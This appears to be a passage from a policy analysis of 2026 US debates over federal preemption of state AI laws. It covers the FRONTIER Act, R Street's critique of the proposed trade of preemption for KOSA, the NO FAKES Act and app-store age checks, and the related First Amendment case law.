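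The same reasoning could apply to state laws on chatbots for children. Idaho, for example, regulates the companies that operate chatbots, which looks like a rule about deployment. But if an operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development and hold it preempted. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's new law and California's requirement that developers summarize their training data. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt the California requirement.

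He is more concerned that the draft would block laws states have not yet written. State legislatures have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to respond to new dangers between 2027 and 2029, when the draft would stop them from regulating development. He would accept Congress preempting state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports if it replaced them with stronger federal ones. This would address R Street's strongest complaint, about states imposing different audit requirements on the same model, while leaving state laws on other subjects in place.

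The draft drew objections from lawmakers, industry and labor. Carson said it turned a floor of state protections into a "federal ceiling". State lawmakers feared losing their power to respond to AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and that NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The leaders of two labor unions rejected the bill as a "giveaway to the AI industry".

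The Examiner's article quotes no one from R Street, and Withrow has no known statement on the draft. A week after the draft's release, he and Thierer criticized a different proposal, the rumored trade for online safety bills, partly because they thought it unlikely to preempt state AI regulation comprehensively. That criticism could also apply to the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which leaves states free to regulate deployment. But the draft would stop states from regulating the capabilities of the most advanced models, which was the minimum Thierer had requested.

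### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Congress had not enacted a law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The executive order, the March recommendations and the FTC's proposed statement had not changed that, because none of them is a statute.

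Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile turned their draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors. The bill is close to the exchange Bullock had recommended.

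On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. That would protect the public in strict states but do little for a company trying to follow a single set of rules. It would also require someone to decide which law is more protective, which would be hard if, for example, New York required more frequent audits and Congress required more thorough ones.

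Senators were working on their own versions. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft that Reuters reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, offered a framework for frontier AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave it a mixed review in October. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a federal framework must be a "unifying, preemptive statute" to help consumers and industry.

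At a Washington conference on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, proposed that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposed even three years of preemption, calling that "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one national standard and warned that small companies might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let conflict preemption deal with direct clashes. Fiefia's proposal would address the objection that one state's rules for frontier models govern everyone else, but it would leave Schruers's members with different state rules on most other uses of AI.

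The November elections made a broad preemption law less likely. Democrats won both chambers, and the FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January 2027. In R Street Institute's review of the results, Thierer predicted that Democrats would prefer investigations to working with the White House on a comprehensive law. He expected states to keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing.

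## The 2026 proposal to trade preemption for online safety bills

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, was negotiating a preemption package with the White House a year later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that, under the proposed deal, the administration would support several of the technology bills she wanted in return for Congress preempting some state AI laws. On 11 June Withrow and Thierer called the bargain "a bad deal" in their R Street Institute commentary. They signed the commentary jointly, and nothing shows who wrote which part.

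### What was confirmed and what was only reported

A spokesperson for Blackburn confirmed to Axios that the senator was leading the negotiation. The package would contain the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act on AI imitations of people, and age verification requirements. The spokesperson denied that the package would preempt all state laws on AI or child safety. A White House official said only that the administration was engaging "across government and industry".

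The spokesperson did not name the App Store Accountability Act, the third bill that Withrow and Thierer criticize. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* mentions it as a possible part of the package, and *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said it was included. Mitchell also reports that White House staff briefed child-safety groups on five points about the package. An official confirmed the meeting but said it had produced no agreement and that the White House had no position on the proposals.

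Withrow and Thierer describe a bargain in which technology firms would support the safety bills in return for preemption. There is less evidence for this than for the talks with Senator Marsha Blackburn, and it does not show that the industry agreed to a trade. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that the administration met industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, but it had a second motive, because the app-store bill could move some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. OpenAI endorsed KOSA on 13 May, according to Blackburn's office, almost four weeks before the first report of a trade.

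### The fear of "Swiss cheese" preemption

Withrow and Thierer conceded that the details of the preemption were unknown but doubted it would be comprehensive. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, in which existing state AI rules would stand, states could add many more, and Congress would add new federal minimums. Meta, for example, which builds AI models and runs social networks, could have become subject to KOSA's duties and still had to follow the separate frontier-model safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

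Mitchell's account of the White House briefing, published six days later, partly supports Withrow and Thierer. The points on preemption covered state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, as well as state children's safety laws more broadly, including age checks and parental consent for social media and limits on chatbots for minors. The reported list did not include Colorado's AI law or state audit rules for frontier models, so AI developers would have gained little of what R Street had wanted since 2024. But the proposal would have removed some existing state rules, including age-check laws of a kind that R Street itself opposes, so Withrow and Thierer were too pessimistic in suggesting that all existing state rules might survive.

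Other supporters of preemption also rejected the trade. In *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson of ITIF said Congress was wrong to drop the moratorium, but warned that the trade could "sabotage" the debate on every issue involved. She wanted Congress to pass preemption on its own. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, described the deal as trading "free expression online for free markets".

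Preemption had failed twice in Congress in 2025, and the trade was an attempt to win the missing votes, beginning with Blackburn's. Withrow and Thierer conclude that "some degree of state AI preemption is still needed", but they do not explain how it could pass without such a concession.

### KOSA and the duty of care

Withrow and Thierer consider KOSA the most damaging of the three bills. They criticize the version that the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024, which the House never voted on. It would impose a duty of care requiring platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, such as anxiety, depression, eating disorders, bullying and sexual exploitation. Platforms would also have to turn on their strongest privacy settings for minors by default, give parents more controls and undergo independent audits.

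Withrow and Thierer argue that the duty would force platforms to take down anything that could conceivably promote a listed harm. They also argue that letting the FTC decide which speech violated the duty would infringe the First Amendment rights of platforms and users. For example, a teenager's post about living with depression might help one reader and distress another. A platform that cannot predict how the FTC will judge the post has a reason to stop showing it to minors.

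Recent case law partly supports this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The same year, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material online. But KOSA's duty concerns design features, many of which can be regulated without regard to what anyone says. In 2025, the same appeals court declined to block most of another California law, which restricts personalized feeds for minors. An FTC case against endless scrolling would therefore be much more likely to succeed than one against recommending posts about depression. Withrow and Thierer treat the whole duty as unconstitutional, but courts would more likely allow some uses of it and forbid others.

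Their choice of text also matters because the version that Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, introduced in 2025 covers anxiety and depression only when they are diagnosable disorders related to compulsive use of a platform. It also bars the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints. These changes partly answer the complaint about vagueness, but a platform would still have to guess which designs the FTC would find careless.

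The commentary adds that KOSA would indirectly force platforms to verify ages. Its sponsors deny this, and the House version includes a clause disclaiming any such requirement. Joe Mullin, in an article on Techdirt's *kids act* page, calls the disclaimer hollow. The House package sets different age rules for different services, and he expects many companies to decide that checking everyone's age is safest. His prediction is plausible for companies that face heavy penalties, but the bill does not order them to check everyone.

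### Age checks in app stores

The App Store Accountability Act would directly require app stores to verify the age of every mobile device user. For anyone under 18, a store would also have to notify a parent and get consent before each new download or major update. A 16-year-old would need a parent's approval to download a newspaper's app, and an adult would have to prove their age before downloading it.

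Withrow and Thierer write that courts have found both age-verification and parental-notification mandates unconstitutional. The R Street Institute web page links those words to two Supreme Court cases. *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) blocked enforcement of a law that pushed commercial websites to check ages before showing sexual material. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the majority doubted that a state may require parental consent before children can access speech.

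The first half of their claim was out of date by June 2026, because age verification was no longer suspect in itself. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which the commentary does not mention, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, that a state may therefore ask for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law can survive if it advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

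*Paxton* does not justify the app-store bill, however, because the bill covers apps of every kind. Minors have a First Amendment right to read the news, study scripture or learn a language, so the majority's main premise does not apply. A federal judge in Texas reached that conclusion in December 2025, when he blocked the state's app-store law before it took effect. He compared the law to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and demand a parent's consent before a child could enter. The ruling was preliminary, and Texas could appeal.

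In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi keep enforcing age checks and parental consent for social media during a lawsuit, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. The law in this area remains unsettled. Withrow and Thierer are therefore probably right about the App Store Accountability Act, but for a narrower reason than the one they give.

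### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in realistic digital copies of their voice or likeness. Someone who found an unauthorized copy could notify the platform hosting it, and the platform would have to take it down or risk liability.

Withrow and Thierer accept the aim of stopping fraudulent copies, but they think the bill defines the new right far too broadly and gives little recourse to people whose posts are removed. They predict that complainants would use it against satire, political cartoons and historical portrayals. The 2025 version exempts satire, parody, news and documentaries, which would help a comedian who was sued but would help less against a takedown notice. A platform avoids any risk by removing a sketch, whereas leaving it up risks a court ruling that it isn't satire. Because the bill creates an intellectual property right, platforms could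 not rely on Section 230, which does not cover such claims.

This is a good objection to the takedown system but a weaker constitutional argument. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that a performer could sue a television station for broadcasting his entire human-cannonball act without permission, so the First Amendment does not rule out rights of this general kind. Congress could also keep the bill and answer much of the complaint by letting people contest a removal quickly.

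### The supporters' reply

Senator Marsha Blackburn told The Washington Times (2026) that she had favored preemption since 2012, when she and Peter Welch introduced a privacy bill with "one set of rules" and the FTC as the only regulator. As in 2025, her condition was that federal protections come with it. Her office contrasts "AI amnesty" with federal standards that would replace the patchwork of state laws, and says her draft law would create one rulebook protecting children and creators, among others. The order matters for bargaining because technology companies that already have preemption have little reason to accept a child-safety law they dislike.

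Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that in any such bargain Congress should preempt only as much as the new federal protections cover. Under that rule, KOSA could justify replacing state laws on how social networks treat minors, but not state laws on hiring software or frontier models. The result would have been the incomplete preemption that Withrow and Thierer feared. But a deal broad enough to satisfy R Street would have lost the support of child-safety groups, which the trade was meant to win.

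Those groups also risked leaving families with neither the federal protection nor the state laws it replaced. Withrow and Thierer warn that all three bills would end up in long constitutional litigation. Courts that strike down part of a statute usually leave the rest in force, so a court could have blocked the duty of care and kept the preemption clause.

### Parental tools instead of mandates

In their R Street Institute commentary, Withrow and Thierer recommend using the safety controls that companies already offer rather than passing the three bills. They name Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X, Snapchat and Discord among the companies that had recently introduced new controls. Families could choose the controls that suited them. This approach would avoid age checks, which Withrow and Thierer consider a threat to privacy, and compliance costs, which they think would weaken competition.

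KOSA's sponsors reply that platforms have repeatedly failed to protect children on their own. Optional controls help only the children whose parents find them and turn them on, while KOSA would make the strictest settings the default. Withrow and Thierer give no figures on how many families use the tools or how well the tools work. It is hard to know how many of these controls companies would have built without legal pressure. The Daily Signal reported in July that state attorneys general were suing some of the largest AI companies and that lawmakers in 27 states had introduced hundreds of child-safety bills in six months.

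Withrow also spoke at ITIF's June webinar on chatbots, which covered two bills, the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, and what parents, platforms and policymakers could do "without bans". As first introduced, the GUARD Act would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors and required them to verify users' ages. Cruz's CHATBOT Act has sponsors in both parties. The webinar's theme fits Withrow's preference for parental tools, as does Withrow's 2025 testimony against New Hampshire's device-filter bill. But ITIF wrote the webinar's description, so it is only weak evidence of which chatbot rules, if any, Withrow would accept.

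### What became of the offer

The talks ran into difficulty within weeks. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on 24 June that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws and that factions in the White House disagreed about how much to preempt. The House and Senate were also far from agreement. That week a House committee presented its own package, the KIDS Act, whose version of KOSA had no duty of care. Blackburn objected that without the duty, companies would go on "putting profit before the safety of our children".

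The House passed the KIDS Act by a wide margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the Senate to reject it, and McKinney (2026) wrote for the group in *The House Passed The KIDS Act* that the package sought to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. Several senators instead called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty of care by voice vote, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced.

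Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that members of each chamber regarded the duty of care as a red line. The trade had not gone through by early December.

Meanwhile, the White House had turned to voluntary commitments and signed an accord on frontier AI safety with six companies on 29 September. States kept legislating, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 child online safety bills that month. One bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay and personalized feeds. Another requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits.

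The November elections weakened the White House's bargaining position. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Blumenthal will be in the majority. KOSA's supporters will have less need to trade preemption for Republican votes, although President Trump could still veto the bill.
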